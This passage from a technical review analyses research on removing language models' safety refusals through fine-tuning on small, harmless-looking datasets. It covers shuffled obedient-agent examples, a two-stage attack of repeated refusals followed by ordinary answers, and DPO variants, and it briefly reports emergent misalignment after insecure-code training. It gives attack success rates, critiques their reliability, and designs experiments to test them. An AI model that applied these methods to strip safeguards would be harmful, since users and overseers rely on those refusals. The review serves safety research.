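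Later in the paper, Xie and colleagues used shuffled obedient-agent data again, as one of the attacks they compared with their own. This time they fine-tuned ten models and tested them on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | Mean score (1 to 5) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.02 | 50.00% |
| Llama-3-8b | 1.93 | 40.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-3-8b | 2.24 | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 3.41 | 50.38% |
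| Qwen3-8b | 2.86 | 48.08% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.32 | 19.23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.14 | 17.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.02 | 48.85% |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 11.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.95 | 16.15% |

Llama-2-7b's success rate, which had dropped to 8%, is now 50%. Xie and colleagues may have trained the model on a different shuffle, or the training run may have turned out differently for some other reason. Either explanation is more likely than the larger test set, because a model that answers half of AdvBench should answer about 25 of the 50 requests in the subset, not 4, unless those 50 are unusually hard. Taken at face value, the two shuffled results are 42 points apart, while the higher one is only 28 points below the result for the original order.

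The 50% probably also comes from a single run. Nine of the ten rates correspond to a whole number of requests out of 520, which would be unlikely if they were averages over several runs.

Xie and colleagues also give this attack's average success rate as 28.94% in their text but 32.23% in their table. The ten rates in the table do average 32.23%. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier draft.

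A more serious problem is that the two numbers for Llama-2-7b contradict each other. A successful reply scores at least 4 and any other reply scores at least 1, so a model with a 50% success rate must have a mean score of at least 2.5. The table gives 2.02. If that mean is correct, the success rate is at most 34% and could be much lower. Llama-3-8b has the same problem. Its mean of 1.93 implies a success rate of at most 31%, but the table gives 40.75%. Without the underlying scores, we can't tell which numbers are wrong. The 50% is therefore weak evidence about how a typical shuffle performs, but it does show that 8% should not be treated as the standard result.

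The scores for GPT-4o are possible but odd, and the oddity matters more for the argument. Its success rate of 11.15% is the lowest of the ten, yet its mean score is the second highest. Even if every successful reply scored 5, the rest must average about 2.9, and none can score more than 3. At most 4% of all the replies can have the lowest score, which is the score for a plain refusal. So if the numbers are right, GPT-4o hardly refused anything after training on the shuffled data. Most of its replies must have been in the middle category, which covers vague answers and empty promises to comply.

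This would support the suspicion that shuffled data can remove refusals without producing useful harmful answers. It also undermines Xie and colleagues' conclusion from the table that stronger models resist the dataset better. They suggest that the dataset's "semantic-level inducement", meaning the use of its text to persuade the model to be obedient, works on weaker models but not on stronger ones. This explanation fits poorly with their earlier argument that meaning is not the main reason the dataset works.

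It is unclear how much the results would vary if the order stayed the same. Fraser and colleagues found a variation of at most nine points between random seeds, which is small next to a fall of 70. But they were fine-tuning a one-billion-weight Llama on Dolly, a far larger dataset, and ten examples may well give less stable results. Lee and colleagues, for example, got mixed results from five harmful pairs on OLMo-2-13B, although the pairs also differed between runs.

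Xie and colleagues give no error bars and point to their 520 test requests instead. Testing on many requests measures one fine-tuned model more precisely, but it cannot show how much the model would differ after another training run. They did look into this for their two-stage method, using six dataset combinations on each of three models, and every success rate was between 91.7% and 96.1%. They report nothing comparable for the obedient-agent dataset, which seems much less stable.

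The same uncertainty affects the reworded, all-tasks and repeated versions. If one set of ten examples can give a success rate of 78% in one run and 8% in another, a single run of a different set is weak evidence of why its rate is higher or lower.

The experiments show that the meaning of the ten examples does not determine the result. After fine-tuning on the same words, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 39 of 50 harmful requests in one run and 4 in another, so a success rate quoted for this dataset should come with the order of the examples and the number of runs. Showing that the order caused this difference would require several runs of the original order and of each shuffle, with different seeds. If the original order also sometimes produced a rate of around 8%, variation between runs would be enough to explain the worst shuffle.

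## What a change of order can and cannot show

The order of the examples can affect fine-tuning only if different examples go into different updates. At a batch size of 1, each example gets its own update, and every update after the first starts from weights that earlier examples have changed. At a batch size of 10, each update uses ten examples together, so the order of those ten has no effect.

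### When one batch holds the whole dataset

If each batch is the whole dataset of ten examples, shuffling the file changes the order in which the software adds the ten gradients but not their sum, so the first update of plain gradient descent stays the same. Each later update then starts from the same weights as it would have without the shuffle, and uses the same ten gradients. The same is true of AdamW, because it updates its running averages of past gradients once per batch, and the shuffle doesn't change which examples are in each batch.

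The only exception is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AdamW can enlarge such differences because it rescales the step for each weight, so a tiny gradient with the wrong sign can move its weight noticeably in the wrong direction. Still, these errors don't depend systematically on which examples come first in the file.

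Qi and colleagues put all ten obedient-agent examples in every batch when they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, and its harmfulness rate still reached 72.1% after five updates. The ten examples can therefore undo most of this model's refusals even when their order has no effect, at least under the obedience prompt used in the test. Similarity among the first five answers can't explain the result, because every update used all ten, but similarity among all ten still could, since it affects the sum of the gradients. It is still unclear whether order matters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI's service chose the batch size.

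The batch size in the shuffling test is uncertain. Xie and colleagues report a batch size of 1, but mainly for their two-stage attack, and they say they copied a 2023 setting, which used 10.

If the batch size was 10, shuffling changed only rounding, and the fall from 78% to 8% only shows how unstable the results are. If the batch size was 1, order could have caused the fall, but the finding would apply only to training on one example at a time and could not explain why the attack worked on Llama in 2023.

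A batch size of 1 is more likely, because rounding alone would rarely produce a 70-point gap. How large an effect should order have when each update uses only one example?

### Two updates in either order

Take two examples, A and B, and plain gradient updates with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting weights $\theta$. Training on A first gives $\theta - \eta g_A$. The gradient of B at this new point is no longer $g_B$, because the weights have moved. To a good approximation it is $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$, where $H_B$, the Hessian of B's loss, is a table of second derivatives that gives the change in B's gradient as the weights change. The two orders therefore end at

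$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$$

$$\theta_{BA} \approx \theta - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_A g_B$$

Everything proportional to $\eta$ is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract them:

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 (H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$$

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and B's loss is $2(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. A's gradient is $\theta - 1$ and B's is $4(\theta+1)$.

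| Training | After the first update | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | −0.34 |
| B, then A | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Both in one update | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The last row adds the two gradients instead of averaging them, so that it is comparable with two separate updates. The two orders end 0.08 apart, which matches the formula: $0.1^2 \times (4 \times (-1) - 1 \times 4) = -0.08$. The formula is exact here because both losses are quadratic.

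Halving the learning rate to 0.05 moves the endpoints to −0.16 and −0.14. The combined update travels half as far, to −0.15. The gap between the orders shrinks to a quarter of its size, from 0.08 to 0.02, because the gap is second order in $\eta$.

In this example, the last update has more influence. Training on A first pushes the weight away from B's optimum, which makes B's gradient larger. This requires the two examples to have different optima, because the order would make no difference to a single weight if both losses were lowest at the same value.

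Order can matter more in longer runs. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) expands a whole epoch of plain gradient updates in this way. The part proportional to $\eta$ is again the same for every order, and the $\eta^2$ part has one term for each pair of batches. Ten examples at batch size 1 make 45 pairs, so the combined effect may not be small even if each term is.

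Shumailov and colleagues then chose orders to do as much damage as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, rearranging whole batches lowered a classifier's accuracy from about 91% to between 78% and 80%. Regrouping the images into different batches lowered it to about 30% or less. On a set of news articles, rearranging whole batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while regrouping the articles cut it by up to 34 points. Which examples share a batch can therefore matter much more than the order of the batches. With batches of two to nine examples, shuffling a set of ten changes both.

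Order effects can also build up when the same order repeats in every epoch. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small network from scratch to add numbers modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible sums. With a new random order each epoch, the network got 0.30% of the test sums right after 5,000 epochs. Networks trained with two fixed orders, one of them random, reached 99.5% after 487 and 659 epochs. The examples were identical, so order alone can determine whether a network learns something.

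But LeDoux chose a task with too little data for ordinary training to succeed. With a smaller prime and 26.5% of the possible sums, the network also learned when the order changed every epoch, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster. Training for ten passes over ten chat examples is also very different from training for hundreds of passes over 300,000 sums. The experiment shows that order effects are not always small, but it does not show how much order affects refusals.

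### Optimisers with memory

People usually fine-tune language models with AdamW instead of plain gradient updates. AdamW moves the weights according to a running average of recent gradients, which makes order matter more. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that with such an optimiser, the gap between two orders is generally proportional to $\eta$ instead of $\eta^2$.

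The simplest optimiser of this kind is momentum. It keeps an average $m$, updates it with each new gradient $g$, and moves the weights along $m$:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta m_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta) g, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, m_{\text{new}}$$

With the common value $\beta = 0.9$, an update uses only a tenth of the current gradient, and the rest of that gradient's effect is spread over the following updates. Training therefore stops before an example near the end of the run has had its full effect. Over $K$ updates, the gradient at position $r$ gets a total weight of $1 - \beta^{K-r+1}$. AdamW spreads out each gradient's effect in the same way, but it also corrects for its average starting at zero, which gives the first few gradients even more weight.

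Putting ten updates and $\beta = 0.9$ into Sweeney's formulas, with the optimiser starting fresh, gives these weights:

| Position in the file | Momentum | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Under AdamW, the first five examples together carry about 3.5 times the weight of the last five. (The AdamW column treats the rescaling of each weight as fixed, which is only a rough approximation at the start of a run.)

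In the original order of the obedient-agent dataset, the declarations of obedience come first, so a single pass at batch size 1 would give them most of the influence. Shuffling would shift some of that influence to the harmless tasks. The first five positions could therefore matter more simply because of the optimiser, whether or not the answers in them resemble one another.

The first example's advantage shrinks with repetition, because any effect an example has not yet had by the end of one epoch carries over into the next. Over ten epochs, the same formula makes the first example count about 1.3 times as much as the last, down from 17 times in a single epoch. The formula also assumes constant gradients, which can't be right for a run that turns a model from refusing to complying. Early updates change the starting point for all later ones, so their real influence could be larger or smaller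 than the calculated value.

Sweeney tested the theory by restarting Pythia-1B, a small open model, from one saved state with different orders and learning rates. The variance between orders grew as a power of the learning rate, with measured exponents of 4.00 for plain updates, 2.00 for momentum and 1.83 for AdamW. Because variance scales with the square of the gap, these exponents roughly match gaps proportional to $\eta^2$ for plain updates and $\eta$ for momentum and AdamW.

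In a more practical experiment, Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 shuffles of each, and measured the loss on data that the model had not trained on. At the highest of the three learning rates listed, the mixtures' average losses differed by 0.00127, while the standard deviation between shuffles was 0.00422. Someone who compared one run of each would have picked the wrong mixture about 44% of the time.

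These differences in loss are too small to notice in a conversation. Refusals may be more sensitive, because a narrow gap between two probabilities can decide whether a reply begins with "I can't" or "Of course". A small change in the weights could then flip many replies or none, depending on how close the two probabilities already were.

### How much safety scores vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much safety scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned two open models with five random seeds for each dataset, saved each model after every epoch, and tested 150 saved versions. They shuffled the data before each run, so the differences between seeds include the effect of order.

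Fraser and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the nine-point spread in their widest case comes from chance. With 440 test requests, chance alone would spread five scores over less than five points on average. The rest probably comes from training, but not necessarily from order. They used LoRA, so the seed could also change the starting values of the small correction that LoRA trains.

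Their runs took roughly 230 updates per epoch, enough for most chance effects of example order to average out, which is unlikely with a dataset of only ten examples.

Full fine-tuning of Llama-2 adds no new random starting values, and the model does not use dropout (random switching-off of parts of the network during training) by default. If the order of the examples is also fixed, rounding is almost the only source of randomness left. Repeated runs on the original file should then give similar models, so it is less likely that the 78% was a chance result that would have changed in a second run on the same file.

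The original order may still have been lucky. Each order of the ten examples might give a stable result, with results varying widely between orders for no simple reason. The original might score 78%, one shuffle 8% and another 50%, even if the position of the declarations had no effect. Repeating the original order would not reveal this. Detecting it would require comparing many orders that put the declarations first with many that put them elsewhere.

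### When the examples are in the prompt

A model can also pick up behaviour from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, measured how the order of such examples affects refusals. They filled the earlier turns of a conversation with 32 harmless requests and 32 harmful ones, all with helpful answers, and asked a new harmful question. They tried five arrangements on four models, with 1,404 test questions and two random selections of examples for each. They used a classifier to detect refusals, so a willing answer with no useful content could count as compliance.

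Three of the models complied most when all the harmful examples came last, right before the new question. Alternating and random orders produced the next highest compliance. Compliance was lowest when the harmful examples came first or in the middle, with nearly the same result for both. Compliance apparently depended on whether there were harmful examples close to the question.

| Model | Gap between harmful examples last and first |
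|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | About 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Hardly any |

With 2,808 replies per arrangement, sampling error is about one percentage point, which is too small to explain these gaps. Order alone can therefore greatly change how often a model refuses.

The order of examples works differently in fine-tuning than in a prompt, so the shuffling result should not be read in the same way. In a prompt, all the examples are still available when the model answers, and the last ones are closest to the answer. After fine-tuning, only their effect on the weights remains. The direction of the order effect may also differ, because later examples count more in a prompt, while AdamW's memory gives more weight to early ones.

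Harmless examples also have different effects in fine-tuning and in prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary data often weakens refusals, but in the prompt experiments, adding harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B comply less often with harmful questions. Dai and Patel suggest that such examples reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. So an order that works in a prompt is reasonable to try in fine-tuning, but its effect there is not evidence about what fine-tuning does.

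### How to test content, order and repetition separately

Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one variable at a time, but Xie and colleagues often changed several at once in their versions of the obedient-agent dataset. A cleaner experiment could keep the five harmless tasks and use four versions of the other five examples. Those five answers would either declare obedience or make an unrelated statement, such as a description of a library, and would use either five different wordings or one wording repeated five times. The questions and the length of the answers would stay the same in all four versions.

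Each version would then need to be tested in many orders, some with the block of five statements first, some with it last and some with the statements mixed among the tasks. The original dataset contains two pairs of identical answers. If orders that differ only by swapping identical answers count as the same, 3,600 orders put the statements first, including the published one. Twenty orders of each kind would show whether the position of the block matters or whether the published order happened to work well.

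The explanations predict different results:

| If refusals weaken because of ... | ... then the experiment should show |
|---|---|
| A new identity | More harmful answers after declarations of obedience than after unrelated statements, in any order |
| Similar answers | More harmful answers with one repeated wording, in any order and at any batch size |
| Similar answers at the start | An advantage for the repeated wording that is largest when the block comes first and disappears at batch size 10 |
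| Ending on the tasks | More harmful answers when the block comes first, even with five different wordings |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, if identical declarations of obedience did far more damage than either varied declarations or identical unrelated statements, repetition would be strengthening the effect of the obedient identity, and both would be part of the explanation.

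Every version also needs a control in which one batch holds all ten examples. Running this control with several orders is a useful check, because any difference between them must come from rounding or scoring. If a shuffle still moved the attack success rate by tens of points, something other than order would be responsible.

The control makes only a tenth as many updates per epoch as training at batch size 1, so a single run cannot match both the number of epochs and the number of updates. Matching the updates would take 100 epochs instead of ten. The safest choice is to run the control twice, once with the same number of epochs and once with the same number of updates.

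A simpler mistake that could ruin the whole experiment is leaving automatic reshuffling on. Much training software reshuffles the data at the start of every epoch unless the user turns this off. Both runs would then train on randomly ordered data, whether they started from the original file or a shuffled one, so comparing them would not test the effect of order.

For the number of runs, Sweeney gives a formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

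$$n \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between orders. The two mixtures of mathematics and code would have needed more than 170 runs each. Nobody has published $\sigma$ for the obedient-agent dataset. If it were 20 points, 20 orders per condition would be enough to detect a difference of about 18 points. A difference of 70 points would need only two runs on each side, although anyone who doesn't know $\sigma$ in advance should do more.

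Testing on a sample of requests also adds error. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $N$ requests, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The worst shuffle gave 4 harmful answers out of 50, or 8%, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits such small counts, runs from 3% to 19%. For the original order, which gave 39 out of 50, it runs from 65% to 87%. Fifty requests are therefore enough to tell these two models apart, but not to reliably separate a model at 8% from one at 15%.

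Using all 520 AdvBench requests would reduce the error to at most about two points, but variation between orders is probably the larger problem, so extra computing time is better used for testing more orders. Xie and colleagues report that fine-tuning an open model on ten examples took less than two minutes on two graphics processors. At that rate, testing four versions with 60 orders each would take 240 runs, or about eight hours.

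Researchers should count plain refusals, replies that promise help but don't give it, and harmful answers separately, rather than use a single score. In one condition of Dai and Patel's prompt experiments, every example answer began with "Sure I can help with that!", and Llama-3.1-8B copied this opening in about half of its refusals. A fine-tuned model could also learn to begin by agreeing to help and then refuse.

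## Repeated refusals followed by ordinary answers

Xie and colleagues' two-stage method tests repetition without any promises of obedience. They took their idea about similar first answers to its limit by making the first ten answers the same refusal.

### Ten refusals, then ten answers

A model first learned to give the same one-sentence refusal to ten harmless questions, after which it refused every request, harmless or not. It then learned normal, helpful answers to the same ten questions. The training data for both stages contained no dangerous requests or declarations of obedience.

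The resulting models answered nearly all of the 520 AdvBench requests. Their attack success rate averaged 94.84% across ten models, ranging from 92.57% for Llama-2-7b to 97.50% for GPT-4o. The average after training on openly harmful data was 97.25%.

The two-stage method also roughly matches training on harmful data under other judges. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison on six test sets with two other scoring methods. With the HarmBench classifier, the averages were about 76% for the two-stage method and 75% for ten openly harmful examples. With a strict version of StrongREJECT, which required a reply to score above 4 out of 5 for both detail and persuasiveness, they were about 39% and 42%.

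As a control, the researchers skipped the refusal stage and trained only on the ordinary answers. The attack then succeeded on 23 of 520 requests (4.42%) for Llama-2-7b, and the success rate was also near zero for many of the other models. In these models, training on ten ordinary answers therefore did little to weaken safety refusals unless the refusal stage came first.

The control's one weakness is that skipping a stage also means less training. A fairer control would replace the refusal stage with an equally long stage on ordinary answers. The rate would probably stay low, since an aligned model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway, but Xie and colleagues do not report this run.

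Other groups have had mixed results with the method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found a loss of refusals in small models, but it tested only 50 requests and counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B and got success rates of 3.67% with full fine-tuning and 10.00% with LoRA, both below the 11.33% they report for the original model. They trained for much less time than Xie and colleagues did, so the new refusals may have survived the answer stage. OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked their attempts to repeat the experiment on the GPT-4.1 models.

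### From identical answers to a sharp minimum

Xie and colleagues explain their result as a chain of causes and offer a measurement for each step. Training on identical answers makes the model overfit, which leaves it at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights has a large effect. From there, training on harmless data moves the weights in much the same direction as harmful data would.

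A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it applies them where they don't belong. Here, that means giving the memorised refusal to any question at all. To vary the degree of overfitting, Xie and colleagues paired ten harmless questions with six sets of answers, ranging from very similar to varied, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on each set. They then measured how alike each model's answers to different questions were, using cosine similarity:

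$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers, $a \cdot b$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. To compare texts, a program first turns each one into a list of numbers.

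The more alike the training answers were, the more alike the model's own answers became. The six sets therefore produced different degrees of uniformity, but this is roughly what one would expect from any training, and it does not yet show whether refusals had become fragile.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless requests, each paired with the same refusal. The model then gave that refusal, word for word, to all 520 AdvBench requests and to 200 new harmless requests.

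The next link is sharpness, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Near a minimum $\theta^*$, a small change $\delta$ in the weights gives a loss of about

$$L(\theta^* + \delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. In a model with a single weight, a second derivative of 100 means that moving the weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. With a second derivative of 1, the same move adds only 0.005.

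Xie and colleagues shifted all of Llama-2-7b's weights by different amounts along two random directions and plotted the loss as a surface. Around the model's original weights, the surface was much steeper after the refusal stage than for a model that hadn't overfitted. This supports the claim that the memorised refusals are easy to disturb. But the plots measure loss on the fine-tuning data, so they don't show that refusals of harmful requests are equally easy to disturb. Two random directions are also a tiny sample of the billions possible, and fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random.

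Overfitting also doesn't guarantee a sharp minimum. Suppose a token competes with only one alternative, and the model gives it probability $p$. The second derivative of its loss with respect to the model's score for that token is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The loss around a perfectly memorised answer is therefore almost flat with respect to these scores. Sharpness with respect to the weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores, so it has to be measured. A plot can do this roughly.

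### Gradients from harmless and harmful data

The last link concerns what happens when the overfitted model learns ordinary answers. Let $g_{\text{ord}}$ be the gradient from ordinary data and $g_{\text{harm}}$ the gradient from harmful requests with compliant answers. A plain update on the ordinary data changes the loss on the harmful data by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}} \approx -\eta \, \lVert g_{\text{harm}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{ord}} \rVert \cos(g_{\text{harm}}, g_{\text{ord}})$$

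When the cosine is positive, learning a harmless answer makes harmful answers more likely too, and the effect grows with the size of the ordinary gradient.

That gradient is small in an aligned model because the model already answers harmless questions helpfully. It is large after the refusal stage because every helpful answer has to replace a memorised refusal. This would explain why the control did so little damage.

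To check the direction, Xie and colleagues further trained each of the six models, which were overfitted to different degrees, on harmless data and on harmful data. At every epoch they recorded the cosine similarity between the gradients from the two kinds of data. The similarity stayed high for several epochs in the most overfitted model and generally fell sooner in the others.

This is the most relevant of the three measurements because it connects harmless data with harmful answers. But a model that refuses everything must unlearn its refusals in order to fit either kind of data, so the two gradients should partly agree whether the minimum is sharp or flat.

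Xie and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for any of these six models. The models had already gone through both stages, and measuring their success rates would have been the most direct test of whether repetition makes refusals fragile. If it does, the success rate should fall steadily from the most uniform set of answers to the most varied. The gradients suggest that it might, but they don't measure how often the models give harmful answers.

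It is also unclear whether all six sets consist of refusals. Xie and colleagues first describe them as answers of decreasing similarity and later call them "refusal datasets". If the more varied answers were less clearly refusals, the comparison could not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of content.

### Repetition or the refusal of harmless questions

The refusal stage changes two things at once, because all the answers are identical and all of them refuse a harmless question. If the effect depends on the answers being refusals rather than their being identical, the method works because the answer stage trains the model to comply where it would refuse after the first stage. Wang and colleagues explain the damage from other harmless data in the same way.

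Two further controls could separate these explanations. One would use ten differently worded refusals, and the other would repeat an answer that isn't a refusal, such as "The library opens at nine."

| Answers before the answer stage | If repetition is the cause | If refusing harmless questions is the cause | Rate that Xie and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal, repeated | High | High | 94.84% on average |
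| Ten varied refusals | Low | High | None |
| One statement that isn't a refusal, repeated | High | Low | None |
| No earlier stage | Low | Low | 4.42% for Llama-2-7b |

The two explanations make the same predictions for the two conditions that have results, so the experiment shows that the refusal stage matters but not which of its two features is responsible. Both features could be necessary, in which case the two missing controls would each give a low rate.

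Wang and colleagues ran something like the first half of the varied-refusal control, using the same 1,000 harmless requests but with 154 different refusals as the answers. The model still refused 66.5% of new harmless requests, compared with 100% when every answer was the same refusal. The answers were not very varied, though, since 723 of the 1,000 were the same sentence. Wang and colleagues also didn't follow this with training on ordinary answers, so the experiment can't show how easily such training would have undone the refusals.

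Yoon and colleagues come closer to testing both missing controls, but they use a different kind of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred in each case, and varied the rejected answers.

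| Rejected answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One refusal, repeated (three different wordings tried) | 57.60% to 60.13% |
| Ten varied refusals | 68.40% |
| Answers that were not refusals | 21.00% |

The original GPT-4o had a rate of about 12%. Varied refusals did more damage than any single repeated refusal, so repetition was unnecessary. The difference is probably not chance, because changing the wording of the single refusal moved the rate by less than three points. Rejecting answers that weren't refusals had a much smaller effect. Both results favour the refusal explanation.

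They also found that the change spread in a way that fits this explanation. As Llama-3.1-8B learned to reject refusals of harmless requests, it also became less likely to refuse harmful requests it had never seen. In another run, they trained it only on harmless requests that it had wrongly refused, as a well-meaning developer might. Wrongful refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but the attack success rate rose from 11.33% to 87.33%.

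However, DPO directly lowers the probability of refusals and has no stage in which the model memorises one. The results show that training a model not to refuse harmless questions can be enough to undo its other refusals, but they don't rule out that repeated refusals make this easier in supervised fine-tuning.

### Spurious forgetting

Another puzzle is that the model lost refusals it had before the experiment began. It originally declined harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and the answer stage could in principle have restored that pattern after the refusal stage.

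Xie and colleagues call this a case of "spurious forgetting", a term from *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025). In spurious forgetting, a model stops performing a task even though it still has the knowledge it needs, because it has lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge.

Zheng and colleagues trained a new language model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then taught it to answer questions about those facts. When they began teaching it facts about 20,000 other people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. They then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people, and its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining contained no facts about that other half, so the model must have still had those facts.

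Refusals recovered in a similar way. Llama-2-7b-Chat refused every AdvBench request before fine-tuning on ten obedient-agent examples and none afterwards. Ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought its safety score back to about 99%. This suggests fine-tuning hadn't erased the model's ability to recognise a harmful request.

The 99% could also come from a model that refuses everything. Ten refusals can teach a model to do this, as the refusal stage shows, and such a model would get a perfect safety score. The recovery is evidence of intact knowledge only if the restored model still answers harmless requests.

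Spurious forgetting names the kind of loss but doesn't explain why repetition would cause it. A later paper, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), traces it to alignment that affects only the first few tokens of an answer and is therefore easy to undo. Xie and colleagues tested a defence based on this idea, which keeps the first tokens close to those of the aligned model during fine-tuning. The attack success rate on Llama-2-7b was still 92.11%. This doesn't refute the idea, because the helpful answers in the answer stage begin much as the aligned model's would, which leaves little change in the first tokens for the defence to prevent.

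### Repetition in other kinds of training

The best evidence that repetition makes a learned behaviour fragile comes from mathematics. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) used LoRA to train a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to competition problems. Sheikh compared three versions of the training data, using the same number of updates for each, and then trained each model further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

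| Training data | Accuracy before further training | After a mild stage | After a harsh stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Before the further training, it was impossible to tell from these scores which model had seen repeated solutions. Afterwards, only that model had got worse. The last row rules out the small number of problems as the cause, which leaves the repeated texts. The refusal experiment lacks this sort of control. In the other harsh-stage runs, repetition always made the drop in score larger, but by an unpredictable amount, from 12.6 to 61.1 points.

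Five updates of reasoning training after the harsh stage also recovered 98% of the lost reasoning performance, which fits the idea of spurious forgetting.

Sheikh tested whether overconfidence caused the fragility, since repetition makes a model assign higher probability to its usual word choices. Another model trained on solutions that exaggerated those choices, but only once on each solution. It became almost as overconfident as a model trained with repetition, yet lost hardly any accuracy in further training. This counts against a simple version of the overfitting explanation, that overconfidence alone makes a model fragile.

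Part of the fragility may be specific to LoRA. Repetition made the numbers in LoRA's small tables larger, so later updates changed the model's weights more, by a factor of 2.4 in one comparison. This mechanism can't explain Xie and colleagues' result, because they mainly used full fine-tuning on open models, and their method worked less well with LoRA.

The comparison with refusals is only an analogy. The mathematics experiment broke the behaviour that the model had practised. By the same logic, a refusal learned by repetition should be easy to undo, but this doesn't explain why the model's older refusals of harmful requests disappear along with it.

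The evidence on how repetitive refusals affect harmless requests is weaker. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the answers in public safety datasets are unusually repetitive. Only 4.8% to 15.2% of their two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. When the researchers raised the share of safety examples in a small Llama model's training data from 0% to 40%, the rate at which it refused harmless requests rose from 63% to 84%.

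Liu and colleagues blame the repetitive wording, but they changed the number of refusals, not how varied they were. Adding more refusals might have had the same effect even if the wording had varied. The rate was also 63% with no safety examples, so most of it must have another cause. To isolate the effect of repetition, they would need to compare stock refusals with varied ones while keeping the share of safety data fixed.

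In some settings, repeating the same training examples limits how far a change in behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. For the same number of updates, training repeatedly on 500 distinct examples produced less of this wider misbehaviour than training on 6,000.

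This result seems opposite to Xie and colleagues' because the two experiments repeat different things. Training repeatedly on the same 500 pieces of code lets a model memorise each one together with its request, while training on one answer to ten different questions teaches it to ignore the question and give that answer to everything. The insecure-code result may also not apply to small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried that kind of training on a range of models and found consistent misbehaviour only in those with more than 200 billion weights, whereas the open models in the refusal experiment have seven or eight billion.

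## Moving the same keywords within harmless prompts

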